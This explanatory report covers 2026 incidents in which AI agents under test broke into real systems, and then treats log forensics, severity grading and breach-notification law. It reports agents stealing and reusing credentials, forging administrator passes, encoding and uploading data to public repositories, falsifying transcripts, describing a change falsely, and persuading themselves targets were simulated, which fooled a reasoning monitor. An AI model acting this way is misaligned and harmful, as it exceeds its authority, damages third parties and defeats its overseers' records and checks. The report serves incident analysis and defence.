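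The owner also mostly has to trust that the intruder meant well. It can't inspect every machine where a researcher or developer keeps files, and someone else could steal the copy from them. If a well-meaning intruder found the way in, a criminal may have found it earlier. Anthropic reported no sign that anyone besides Cathedral had used the flaws, but it still disabled the affected software until the vendors confirmed a fix.

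The intruder's intentions matter more for salaries and private messages than for a key, because the owner can't replace that information as they could a key. Once somebody has read it, the remaining risk depends mostly on who has the copies and what they do with them.

A model can reduce the exposure by stopping, but only if it stops before it reads the data. In Opus 4.7's exercise, the task required the name of one user, and the model downloaded the email addresses of all 433. If it had stopped after the first, the other 432 addresses would have stayed out of Anthropic's transcripts, whatever the model believed about its permission.

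## How can investigators tell that data were only read?

A server's records look the same whether the person who requested a file only read it or also saved a copy, because the server sent the file either way. The owner's records can show at best which data were sent to the intruder, and only records from the intruder's side can show what happened to the data next.

Investigators rarely get that second set of records when the intruder is human, but they can often get it when the intruder is an AI agent, because the developer usually has the transcript. Even then, the two sets belong to different organisations, and both tend to have gaps.

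### Five kinds of record

The company whose storage key an agent printed would want to know whether the agent opened anything else, whether anyone used the key, and whether any data were sent elsewhere. The company may have four kinds of records to search, and the developer has a fifth.

| Record | What it can show | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access log of a server or website | Which account or address requested which file, and when | What the requester did with the file, and who was really using a stolen login |
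| Database query log | The exact request, and so which entries it could have returned | Often the results. Many databases don't log reads at all unless someone turns this on |
| Outbound traffic record | How much data each machine sent, where and when | What the data were, and most small transfers |
| Cloud audit record | Commands to the cloud provider, the credential behind each one, and whether it worked | Often the reading of individual files, unless the customer has turned that on |
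| Agent transcript | The agent's commands and the output it received | What programs the agent left behind did later, and any run the developer didn't store |

For the storage key, the cloud audit record matters most. If somebody used the key from an unfamiliar address to open the customers' invoices, the record can show this only if the company had switched on logging for individual files. If it hadn't, its engineers could search for two days and still not know whether anyone had opened the invoices. An audit record can also include a command's settings, such as the dry-run setting that Fortune (2026) reported on the agents' destructive commands at Hugging Face.

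Investigators can usually spot the theft of a whole database in traffic records, but almost anything smaller is hard to detect that way. The 433 email addresses that Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded would fill roughly 10 kilobytes, less than most pictures on a web page. In the Hugging Face attack, according to OpenAI, an agent downloaded a 16 MB private archive of test material, encrypted it, and uploaded it in five parts to a public dataset on the same platform. People use Hugging Face to download and upload files, so this much traffic would hardly have stood out. The destinations weren't suspicious either, because the agents sent much of their data through well-known public services.

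Of the five, only the transcript can distinguish what an agent read from what it copied without reading. If an agent saves a list of customers to a file and prints the first ten lines, the company's records show that the whole list went out, while the transcript shows that only ten lines reached the model.

### When the logs show nothing

Companies often announce that they have found "no evidence of exfiltration", which can be true even if nobody looked. A company has evidence that no data were exfiltrated only if it has records that would very probably have shown any copying, and those records show none.

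The difference can be large. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 similar incidents, the intruder copies data out in 30% of them, and the logs record 60% of that copying.

- In 300 incidents, the intruder copied data. The logs reveal this in 180 of them and miss it in 120.
- In the other 700, there was no copying, and the logs are clean.

So 820 incidents have clean logs, and in 120 of those the intruder copied data anyway:

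120 ÷ 820 ≈ 15%

If the logs would catch 95% of copying, they miss only 15 of the 300 cases:

15 ÷ 715 ≈ 2%

A company with no logs at all stays at 30%. All three companies could truthfully say that they had found no evidence of exfiltration.

The result also depends on the starting estimate. Agents copied data out in several of the 2026 incidents, so 30% may be too low for an agent that had administrator access for a day. If the starting estimate is 70%, the chance that the agent copied data despite a clean log is 48% with the weaker logs and 10% with the better ones.

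A log can also provide strong evidence about one kind of data and almost no evidence about another. A traffic record might catch 95% of attempts to take an entire customer database but almost no attempts to take one key. If the record shows no theft, the database is probably safe, but if there was a 30% chance beforehand that somebody took the key, the chance is still about 30%. So Hugging Face's logs could rule out bulk extraction from its internal database and still have missed the smaller uploads that OpenAI described. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, points out that Hugging Face's finding covered only the machines it examined, and that finding no bulk extraction in the reviewed logs doesn't mean that no data left.

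A second kind of record helps if it can detect copying that the first misses. If access logs and traffic records each detect 60% of copying, and their failures are unrelated, both miss it 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). The chance of copying after two clean results is then about 6%. But the second record adds very little if both were on a server where the intruder could delete them.

Hardly anyone knows how much of the copying from their systems would show up in their logs. A company could get a rough idea by having an employee copy a harmless file out of the system and seeing whether anyone can find the transfer in the logs.

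### How Hugging Face rebuilt the attack

Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own. The company says it uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and that several alerts together indicated a break-in. Detection took a while because, according to noze's summary of the company's later timeline, several security tools had produced signals during the attack but the system hadn't connected them or given them a high enough priority. Agents were active inside Hugging Face's infrastructure for about two and a half days.

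While shutting the agents out, staff recovered some of the agents' own logs from the rented container that the agents had used as a base. They matched these with Hugging Face's platform logs and reconstructed about 17,600 actions, which they grouped into about 6,280 clusters, according to the company's summary as quoted by Schneier. Few victims of a break-in obtain the intruder's logs, and without them the account would have been much less detailed. The agents may also have taken actions that staff could not recover.

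The agents had also encoded much of what they sent. According to noze, a plain search of the logs found only 25% of the secrets that decoding the traffic revealed. If Hugging Face had replaced only the keys that the plain search found, most of the stolen keys would still have worked.

AI models did much of this analysis, in hours instead of the usual days. Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, on its own machines. This also kept the credentials in the logs out of another AI company's records.

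### How the testers found out

On 27 June, before the attack, a security alert led OpenAI staff to agents that were using an internal software server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. The alert that exposed the attack came on 19 July, six days after it had ended, and at first nobody connected it with Hugging Face. The two companies made the connection the next day, when they compared their evidence. Some of the same credentials and the outside account where the agents had stored files appeared in both investigations. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's server in its own evidence.

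AISI discovered its incident when it noticed "unusual data transfers" leaving its systems on 28 July, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. Scientific American adds that general network monitoring detected the transfers. AISI could tell from the traffic that something was wrong, but not that an agent had been inventing identities to deceive a software maintainer.

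Anthropic had no alarm of this kind. Until the summer, it monitored some high-risk tests, in some cases live, but generally ran only automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It began a wider search on 23 July because of OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, and had found three incidents by 24 July.

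By 30 July Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations. Neither had noticed anything, so their own logs had not helped them discover the incidents. The logs may not help much afterwards either, because companies often delete detailed logs after a few months, and Anthropic found the January case in August.

The first search missed the January incident because the AI agent that ran it overlooked a set of transcripts from tests that also turned out to have internet access. Staff came across the set while gathering material for outside investigators. The incident was not in the 141,006 transcripts the search covered, so reading those more carefully would not have found it.

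Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed only the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. According to Anthropic, this search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as severe. Finding them again is a useful but small test of the method, since a search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). The search's designers also knew about these four, and milder cases probably leave fewer signs.

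Establishing what happened in an incident can also take much longer than finding the incident. The Opus 4.7 transcript that Anthropic studied most closely contains more than 2,000 actions. Anthropic's July report didn't mention the deleted account, which appeared only in the September assessment. If the company had relied on the July report, it would have checked for stolen data but perhaps not for missing data.

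### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI also let outsiders examine its records. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, worked on its premises with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days there over three visits between 29 July and 16 August and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen that way can't show how many agents saw the message board and stayed out of the attack. After the investigators noted that their data were incomplete, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simple search for use of the main message board, including some they already had. In total, they had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning and more than 70,000 messages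 and files from the board.

Wijk and colleagues checked how complete their sample was by taking 100 random messages and looking for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the sample included the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. But most of the transcripts had small gaps, so they estimate that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

The investigation can't establish what Hugging Face lost, because the extent of the security compromise was outside its scope. The agreed questions covered the models' instructions, reasoning, cooperation and attempts at concealment. The scope also excluded the earlier message boards that agents had used in training, the later break-in at OpenAI, and how well OpenAI had investigated.

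The investigators also couldn't get data directly from OpenAI's systems, only ask for it, and they couldn't question the research model that had carried out most of the attack. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators say that, apart from the places marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some judgement calls in the drafting, but they stand by their conclusions.

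Agents had falsified parts of some transcripts, about 7% of those in the sample, so investigators need to check transcripts against independent logs.

The transcripts were also too long for three people to read, because many ran to millions of words or word fragments. The investigators gave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The copies produced well over a thousand pages of analysis but made some serious mistakes. One missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

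A third account described how an agent had changed a private Hugging Face repository, but it did not make clear that the agent had given the change a false, harmless-looking description. When the investigators had another copy of the model review the episode, it suggested that the first copy may have made the behaviour sound too worrying. The investigators found no case in which the model had lied to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed.

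The investigators couldn't have covered this much material in six days without AI. Their broad findings, such as the existence of the message board, rest on thousands of messages and are hard to doubt. The individual stories are less certain, especially where nobody checked the model's summary against the transcript.

### What the model said it believed

The reasoning in a transcript may not be a reliable account of what a model believed, but Anthropic at first treated it much like one. In its report of 30 July, Anthropic wrote that Claude had believed the systems it attacked were part of the exercise, and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment.

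In September it withdrew that interpretation. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated, and that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

The new assessment shows how unstable those statements were. Researchers stopped the Claude Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it had committed to publishing the malicious package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. By the time it published the package, almost none did, even though it had seen much more evidence that the internet was real.

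When the model admitted some chance of real harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it took back the admission and insisted that everything was simulated. It stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7%. In one exchange, it first estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. When challenged, it called this "a lazy hedge" and lowered the estimate to at most 2%.

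The internal research model's actions were similarly inconsistent with its answers. In 225 of 300 answers, it indicated that it would not continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. It then continued in 210 of those 225 cases, usually after arguing that the targets were simulated or narrowing what it planned to do.

None of this proves that the models secretly knew the truth. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was aware of being misleading. Anthropic also used tools that translate the model's internal activity into text. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model's reasoning called the environment simulated, the translation indicated that the environment was real. But the output of these tools is sometimes made up, and Anthropic regards the result as only weakly suggestive.

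A model's stated reasons can mislead automated reviewers too. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run and look for sabotage or extreme recklessness. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor also treated the model's argument that everything was simulated as correct. The large search of transcripts found the incident, perhaps because its first stage looked for network addresses regardless of how the model interpreted them.

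Actions alone can also be a poor guide to motives. Hugging Face inferred from the agents' actions that their goal was to steal the test solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' messages, found that the agents were mostly interested in how the test's automatic scoring worked. This conclusion has better support than one model's account of itself would, because hundreds of agents discussed the scoring and spent days running experiments to learn about it.

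An investigator who only needs to know whether data were copied often doesn't need to determine the agent's motive. If an agent writes that it has no use for a customer list, the investigator should still check for saved copies. If it writes that it has put the list in an outside storage account, the investigator should check that account, and search elsewhere if the list isn't there.

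## How is the severity of such an incident graded?

Once investigators know roughly what an intruder read, someone has to grade how serious the incident was. The grade affects how many people work on the response and, under some laws, whom the company must tell. Several official grading methods exist, but they work much better when the intruder read personal data than when the intruder read a key.

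### Rating the data in advance

FIPS 199, the federal standard in which NIST set out confidentiality, integrity and availability, also contains a three-level scale for impact. Agencies estimate how the unauthorised disclosure of a given kind of information would affect the organisation or individuals. The impact is low if the effect would be limited, moderate if it would be serious, and high if it would be severe or catastrophic.

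Reading alone can therefore reach the top of the scale. But agencies rate information and the systems that hold it, usually before any incident, and the rating doesn't change with what an intruder does. A hospital's patient records keep the same rating whether someone later opens one or all of them. A system also normally takes the rating of the most sensitive information on it, so an intruder can get into a system rated high and read only low-rated information, such as a holiday calendar.

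### Rating the flaw

News reports about break-ins often quote a score out of ten, usually from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws in software. An analyst assumes a reasonable worst case when giving each flaw a base score, which users can then adjust to their own circumstances.

One input is the effect on confidentiality, which can be none, low or high. CERT/CC's *Confidentiality Impact to the Vulnerable System*, a reference page from a US centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, defines these levels. The effect is low if the attacker gets some restricted information but can't choose what, or if the loss is limited in some other way. It is high if the attacker gets everything, or gets only a little but its disclosure does direct and serious damage, the standard examples being an administrator's password and a web server's private keys. So an analyst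 can rate the loss of one password as highly as the loss of everything on the server, which seems right.

Under version 4.0 of CVSS, a flaw that only lets people read data can score nearly as high as one that also lets them alter and destroy it. A flaw that lets anyone on the internet read everything on a server, with no login and no special conditions, but not change anything or affect other systems, has a base score of 8.7. If it also let people alter and destroy everything on the server, the score would be 9.3. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) labels scores from 7.0 to 8.9 as high and anything above that as critical.

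But 8.7 is the flaw's score, and it would be the same if nobody had ever exploited the flaw. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), the official specification, lists the number of customers affected and the money lost in a breach among the factors outside its scope. Some intrusions also involve no software flaw to score, such as when an agent finds a working password on a public web page and logs in with it.

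### Rating the incident

NIST has separate guidance for organisations that are dealing with an incident. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), which replaced a version from 2012, tells them not to handle incidents on a first-come, first-served basis. They should set priorities using a list of risk factors, for example:

- how critical the affected system is
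- the effect on the organisation's work
- the effect on its data
- how far the intrusion has got
- who the intruder is
- how easily the organisation can recover

NIST attaches no numbers to these factors and lets each organisation choose its own list, so two companies can both follow the guidance and grade the same incident differently. NIST also warns that determining an incident's magnitude is often one of the hardest parts of the response, and that an organisation may underestimate it by looking only at the systems it already knows about. If an agent has read a key, the other places to look include every system the key opens.

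CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* describe a national scale for the United States, which uses eight inputs to place an incident on one of seven levels, from white (negligible) to black (emergency). The level depends on the incident's effect on the country. Even the middle level, yellow, is for incidents that may affect things like public health, national security or public confidence. An incident in which an agent reads a small company's customer list would almost certainly rank below yellow, even if it seriously harmed the company.

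The list of categories for the information involved is more useful for access-only incidents. A "privacy data breach" or a "proprietary information breach" requires only that the information has lost its confidentiality, so reading is enough. A "core credential compromise" is more serious and covers, for example, the passwords of people who administer a whole network, but its definition requires that the credentials "have been exfiltrated". Taken literally, this excludes an intruder who reads such a password on a screen and memorises it. A remote AI agent that reads it probably meets the definition, because reading the password sends it to the model provider's computers. It would be odd to grade the two cases differently, since both the intruder and the agent can now log in.

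CISA also asks agencies how well they can recover from an incident. The worst answer is "not recoverable", for example when someone has taken sensitive data and posted it publicly. A company that has lost a key can usually replace it in a predictable time with its own staff, which is the best answer. The loss of a key can therefore rank near the top of the other list for severity and at the bottom of this one.

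### ENISA's formula for personal data

The most explicit arithmetic comes from Europe. ENISA's *Recommendations for a methodology of the assessment of severity of personal data* (2013) is a working document that the EU's cybersecurity agency wrote with experts from the Greek and German data protection authorities. It measures how badly a breach could affect the people in the data:

severity = data type × ease of identification + circumstances

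| Input | Values | How the assessor chooses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data type | 1 to 4 | Start at 1 for simple data such as contact details, 2 for behaviour, 3 for finances and 4 for sensitive data such as health, then adjust for the context |
| Ease of identification | 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 | From extremely difficult to immediate |
| Loss of confidentiality | 0, 0.25 or 0.5 | Exposed with no evidence of illegal processing; known recipients; an unknown number of recipients |
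| Loss of integrity | 0, 0.25 or 0.5 | Altered but not misused; possibly misused but recoverable; possibly misused and not recoverable |
| Loss of availability | 0, 0.25 or 0.5 | Easily restored; missing for a time; gone for good |
| Malicious intent | 0 or 0.5 | No or yes |

The last four rows are the circumstances, which the assessor adds together. A result below 2 is low, meaning people may suffer a few annoyances. A result from 2 up to 3 is medium (extra costs, fear, stress), and one from 3 up to 4 is high (stolen money, a lost job). A result of 4 or more is very high, meaning people may never overcome the consequences.

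For example, a database might hold the email addresses and chat histories of a few hundred users, much like the one that Claude Opus 4.7 reached. The assessor might count the chats as ordinary behavioural data (2) and judge that the addresses contain people's names and are easy to find online (1).

- If the database was open to outsiders but there is no evidence that anyone looked, the severity is 2 × 1 + 0 = 2.0, which is medium.
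- If one known recipient has the data, such as the developer of the agent, it is 2 × 1 + 0.25 = 2.25, still medium.
- If an unknown number of people have the data and the intruder was malicious, it is 2 × 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 3.0, which is high.

So proof that an agent read the chats adds only a quarter of a point to the score for leaving them exposed. The formula gives far more weight to the kind of data than to what happened to it. That is cautious, and sensible when logs are poor, but it means good evidence of what the intruder did barely changes the score.

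### How much of the score is judgement?

The score of 2 for the chats was a judgment call. In ENISA's examples, a month of posts shared with friends on a social network scores 2, and a year of them scores 3 because they add up to a detailed profile. Personal messages that may reveal someone's health or sex life score 4. If the chats were messages like these, the same incident with the same known recipient would score 4 × 1 + 0.25 = 4.25, which is very high. If the agent had seen only email addresses that reveal no names and that people don't use publicly, the incident would score 1 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

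The severity grade therefore depends almost entirely on what the users wrote to each other. To assign it, someone has to read at least some of the chats, so another person the users didn't choose sees their messages.

Intent is also hard to score for an AI agent. ENISA counts misconfiguration and human error as non-malicious, and hacking that aims to harm people as malicious. An agent that breaks into a real company while looking for its flag fits neither description well. The break-in is deliberate and the developer's mistake makes it possible, but nobody wants to hurt the users. Malicious intent adds half a point. In the case with one known recipient, this raises the score from 2.25 to 2.75, which is still medium. If the recipients are unknown, the score goes from 2.5 to 3.0 and the severity changes from medium to high.

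The formula measures the effect on one person, so it doesn't include the number of people affected. The score is the same for 101 users as for 10 million, though an assessor adds a flag if there are more than 100. A second flag marks data that strong encryption makes unreadable, as long as the key is safe.

ENISA presents the result as a starting point and warns that the method can't cover every case. An organisation that thinks the severity level is wrong can state the one it considers correct and explain why.

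### Why keys fit badly

A key contains no personal data, so the formula has no data score to multiply. ENISA therefore scores a login by the data it gives access to. Passwords for an online music shop score 1, passwords for a supermarket site that shows people's past shopping lists score 2, and passwords for online banking that allow transfers score 4.

This works well for customers' passwords but less well for the storage key from the earlier example. The key gave access to customers' invoices, which are financial data (3) and usually carry a name and address (1), so the severity is 3.0, or high, even though nobody opened an invoice. Replacing the key and finding no sign of its use in the logs doesn't lower the score, because the formula has no term for either. If the key had given access only to source code containing no personal data, the incident would have no score.

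Hugging Face shows how far apart the two kinds of loss can be. Suppose that the operational records of searches, the only customer records that the agents read there, identified people only by an internal number. Even if an unknown number of outsiders had seen them, the severity would be:

2 × 0.25 + 0.5 = 1.0

That is low. Meanwhile, the agents had administrator access to several groups of the company's machines.

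The agents got much of that access by reading a single production object that held 136 keys. They read it between 20:23 and 21:32 on 11 July, along with other secrets stored on one of Hugging Face's clusters. *Every credential was a read* (2026), an analysis by Delinea, which sells products for managing such access, quotes Hugging Face's verdict that everything afterwards "descends from it".

Two of the 136 credentials led to most of the damage. One was the key to the company's VPN. The other belonged to a connector, a program that passes staff requests on to the clusters. Hugging Face had given the connector the same credential on many clusters, with full administrator rights on each. At 22:43 the agents used it to become administrators on two clusters within one second, and Delinea reports that they reached most of the other clusters that accepted it. OpenAI's later report describes less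 access, with administrator-level access to one connected cluster and the ability to start a privileged program in another.

The severity of this reading came from the strongest keys in the bundle. The amount read is little help in grading it, since an incident report could truthfully describe it as one object or as 136 keys. Two keys can also do more harm together than separately. Hugging Face's code repositories had network protections, so a key to the repositories was of limited use to an outsider. OpenAI reports that the agents could get around those protections once they also had the VPN key.

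Delinea makes a similar point about the two flaws that first let the agents in. One let them read files on a production machine without running any code, and the other let them run code there. Delinea considers the first more important because it gave away the machine's credentials, although most people paid attention to the second. Delinea's ranking is debatable, since by its own account most of the later steps started from the code the agents ran. But one of the credentials from the first flaw was a database password that never expired, and the agents used it that evening to open the only internal database they are known to have breached.

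### The key that other agents found

The events at OpenAI on 19 July involved a key that had leaked several days earlier. On 13 July, agents broke into the server that supplied software packages to OpenAI's test machines and obtained its signing key, which let them issue themselves administrator passes. According to OpenAI, earlier activity connected with the incident left signing-key material, the means to decrypt it, and code for forging passes in a part of the server that anyone on the network could read without logging in.

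On 19 July, in a separate test, agents running on a different model found this material. They hadn't taken part in the theft. They decrypted the key and issued a new pass, which the server accepted, so they didn't have to break in again. They then moved from the server to OpenAI's cloud systems.

Someone grading the original theft on 13 July could easily have rated it too low. Much of what a package server holds is software that anyone can download, and it may hold no personal data. The theft was serious because the key still worked six days later and other agents could find it.

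A stolen signing key is also worse than a stolen pass, because a pass gives an intruder only the access it allows until it expires, while the key lets them keep making new passes. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created. That wouldn't have been enough if the old signing key had still worked, because anyone with a copy could have issued another administrator pass.

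### What to ask about a key that someone has read

No official method covers all of this. The following questions combine the methods above with the cases from 2026. Nobody has tested them as a scale, and answering them gives reasons for a grade rather than a numerical score.

1. **Privilege:** What can someone do with the key, alone or together with other keys read at the same time?
2. **Lifetime:** When will it stop working if nobody does anything?
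3. **Reuse:** Which other systems accept it, and who else may have a copy?
4. **Time to rotation:** How long did it work after the agent read it?
5. **Evidence of use:** Did anyone use it, and would the logs show it if they had?

Privilege comes first because it sets an upper limit on the damage and the owner can look it up without knowing anything about the intruder. A key that can only read a public price list needs little further assessment. Keys that can change systems or create new keys are at the high end of the scale.

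How long a credential stays valid can also decide how severe its exposure is. HiddenLayer, a company that sells security for AI systems, found two public repositories in which the agents had stored material from the Hugging Face attack. HiddenLayer's *Dead Drops in Public* (2026) describes a cloud credential valid for about six hours, two or three of which had passed when the agents posted it. Nearby was a database credential with no expiry date. The cloud credential had expired by the next day, but the database credential would work until somebody replaced it.

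If a credential is reused, the assessor may have to return to the first question. Anyone who examined only one cluster would have thought the connector's credential opened only that cluster. Copies matter just as much, because the owner of a key can't list everyone who has it once it has been somewhere outsiders can copy it. HiddenLayer's two repositories were open to any visitor while the agents were using them. Hugging Face also sends uploaded files to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, where paying researchers can still get them.

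The time to rotation is measured from when the key was read, not from when the owner found out. Even a fast response may be too slow to stop the intruder who read the key. The agents at Hugging Face were using the VPN key by 21:23, at most an hour after they had read it. Replacing the keys the next morning would not have prevented that, but it would still have stopped anyone who found a copy later from using it, like the agents at OpenAI on 19 July.

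Evidence of use comes last because it takes longest to gather and is the easiest to get wrong. If there are signs that somebody used the key, the assessor has to treat the incident as a larger intrusion and grade whatever the key opened. A lack of signs should lower the grade only if the logs would probably have recorded any use. Early findings can also change. Delinea, relying on Hugging Face's July timeline, wrote that the agents had forged passes with the company's signing key and were seen using them to read only their own private datasets. OpenAI later reported that an agent had used a forged pass to download a private file of test material from a user's account.

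The table applies the questions to four keys. The last is the invented one.

| Key | Privilege | Lifetime | Reuse and copies | Time to rotation | Evidence of use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face's connector credential | Administrator | Not reported | Accepted by many clusters | Too late to prevent use | Yes, within about two hours |
| Database credential found by HiddenLayer | Access to a database | No expiry | In a public repository | Not reported | Not reported |
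| OpenAI's package-server signing key | Could create administrator passes | Worked for at least six days | Readable by other agents | Too late to prevent use | Yes, by agents on a different model |
| Storage key in the invented example | Customers' invoices | No expiry | In the developer's transcript | One week | None, in logs that cover individual files |

The company with the storage key would probably give the incident two different grades. On the day the developer calls, the company knows that the key opens every customer's invoices, never expires and has been in somebody else's records for a week. It doesn't yet know whether anyone has used the key, so it should treat the incident as urgent and replace the key that day. Two days later, after cancelling the key and checking the logs, it can reasonably call the incident minor. If it had never switched on logging for individual files, it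 would have no good reason to lower the grade, even after the same repairs.

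## Who must be told, and how soon?

An agent under test breaks into an online marketplace's server and prints one file, which contains three working credentials and the names and email addresses of 400 customers. The agent then stops, without using the credentials or sending the file anywhere.

The marketplace is an American company with a European headquarters in Brussels, customers on both continents and shares listed in New York. One credential opens the storage where the marketplace keeps all its customers' invoices, another its private source code, and the third the service that sends its marketing emails. Three months later the developer finds the file in a transcript, and it sends the marketplace the relevant part at noon on a Monday.

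About a dozen legal duties could apply to this one incident. Some protect the people the data describes, some protect investors or essential services, and the newest deal with dangerous AI models.

### Four hundred names under European law

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to, among other things, "unauthorised disclosure of, or access to, personal data". The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, classifies such access as a confidentiality breach in its *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023). Nobody has to copy the data, misuse them or suffer a loss for a breach to occur, so the marketplace has had one.

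The marketplace must tell the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach "is unlikely to result in a risk" to people's rights and freedoms. According to the EDPB, an organisation is aware once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. In one of its examples, an outsider accidentally receives a customer's data and tells the company, with evidence. The marketplace is in much the same position, so its 72 hours run from noon on Monday to noon on Thursday. If the developer had only mentioned a suspicion, the marketplace could have investigated briefly before the 72 hours began.

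The three months before that Monday don't count towards the deadline. But the GDPR requires organisations to have measures to detect breaches, so the regulator may ask why the marketplace noticed nothing.

It is less clear whether a risk is unlikely. The guidelines discuss a marketing email that shows every recipient the other recipients' addresses. The sender may have to report it if the number of people is large or the list is sensitive, such as a psychotherapist's mailing list. It may not have to if nothing sensitive is revealed and only a "minor number" of addresses is involved. The guidelines don't say which side of the line 400 is on. ENISA's severity formula, which they mention as a useful tool, gives a low score for ordinary contact details with one known recipient:

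1 × 1 + 0.25 = 1.25

The score would be higher if the marketplace sold HIV tests instead of second-hand books, because the list would then suggest something about each customer's health.

The storage key matters more than the list because it opens every customer's invoices. Until the marketplace has checked its logs, it can't say that the breach affects only 400 people. In another example from the guidelines, a flaw let any user of a website open any other user's account. If there is no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw, a reportable breach may not have occurred. By analogy, invoices behind an unused key may not be part of the breach. But the marketplace can show that the key was unused only if its logs would have recorded any use, and checking them could take longer than three days.

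The GDPR allows for this by letting organisations report in phases. The EDPB advises them to notify if in doubt. The marketplace should probably send a short report by Thursday and add the results of the log search later.

The guidelines allow an organisation to take into account that the recipient is "trusted". Their example is a regular supplier that receives a file by mistake. The organisation knows the supplier's procedures and can expect it to follow instructions. The marketplace might likewise argue that there is no real risk because a well-known developer has the data and has promised to delete them. This argument is weaker because the marketplace has no existing relationship with the developer, whose agent broke in, though written confirmation of the deletion would help.

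Even if the marketplace decides not to report, it must keep a record of the breach, and the EDPB recommends that it also write down its reasons. Failing to report when required can lead to a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover.

The marketplace must tell the 400 customers about the breach only if it is likely to cause a high risk to them. Names and email addresses from an ordinary shop probably don't meet that test, but invoices might. The marketplace also doesn't have to tell customers if it acted immediately to make sure that a high risk was no longer likely. Replacing the storage key may count if nobody had used it, but the agent had read the key three months earlier, so the marketplace would need logs for the whole period to show that. If it has to tell customers, it must contact them directly where it reasonably can. Under the guidelines, a press release or company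 blog post isn't enough by itself.

### Has the EU changed the rule?

It hasn't yet, but it may soon. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. LexBlog (2025) compares the current and proposed rules for reporting to the regulator:

| | Current rule | Commission's proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Report to the regulator | Unless a risk is unlikely | Only if a high risk is likely |
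| Deadline | 72 hours | 96 hours |

The change of threshold would matter much more than the extra day. At present, the marketplace has to report a breach unless it has good grounds for thinking a risk is unlikely. Under the proposal, it would have to report only if it had grounds for thinking a high risk was likely, so it would almost certainly not report a breach of 400 ordinary email addresses to the regulator.

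In February 2026, the EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor supported both the higher threshold and the longer deadline, according to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, a set of conference slides.

Member state governments agreed their position on the package on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026), a Spanish analysis from 3 November, stresses that no right or obligation has changed automatically. The marketplace therefore still has to follow the old rule.

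### Patients, and residents of New York and California

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR, but it has a federal rule for health data under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). The rule applies to healthcare providers, insurers and the companies that handle data for them. It doesn't apply to a marketplace, so suppose instead that the file belonged to a clinic and listed 400 of its patients.

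The rule covers the "acquisition, access, use, or disclosure" of health information in a way it doesn't permit. It presumes that any such event is a breach. To rebut the presumption, the clinic has to show a "low probability that the protected health information has been compromised", using at least four factors:

1. **The information:** The file contains names and email addresses but no diagnoses. Still, the fact that somebody is a patient of a fertility clinic is revealing.
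2. **The recipient:** The developer has no wish to misuse the data, but HIPAA's confidentiality rules don't bind it.
3. **Whether anyone acquired or viewed the data:** The agent did, and the transcript proves it.
4. **Mitigation:** The developer can delete its copies and confirm this in writing.

The third factor counts against the clinic, though a developer could argue that no person viewed the data. A dental clinic that got a convincing assurance of deletion might show a low probability of compromise. A fertility clinic would take a considerable risk by staying silent. If the clinic can't rebut the presumption, it must tell the patients without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovering the breach. If the breach affects fewer than 500 people, it can wait until after the end of the year to tell the federal health department.

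Every US state also has its own breach notification law. New York's covers unauthorised "access to or acquisition of" certain computerised data, while California's covers only "unauthorized acquisition". A company that does business in both states could therefore have to notify New Yorkers but not Californians if an AI system reads their data without taking it.

However, neither law protects a name paired only with an email address. Both apply when a name appears with more sensitive data, such as a Social Security number, or when an email address appears with the password to that person's online account. The marketplace's three credentials belong to the company and don't open any customer's account, so the company doesn't have to tell customers in New York or California. The result would be the same in many other states.

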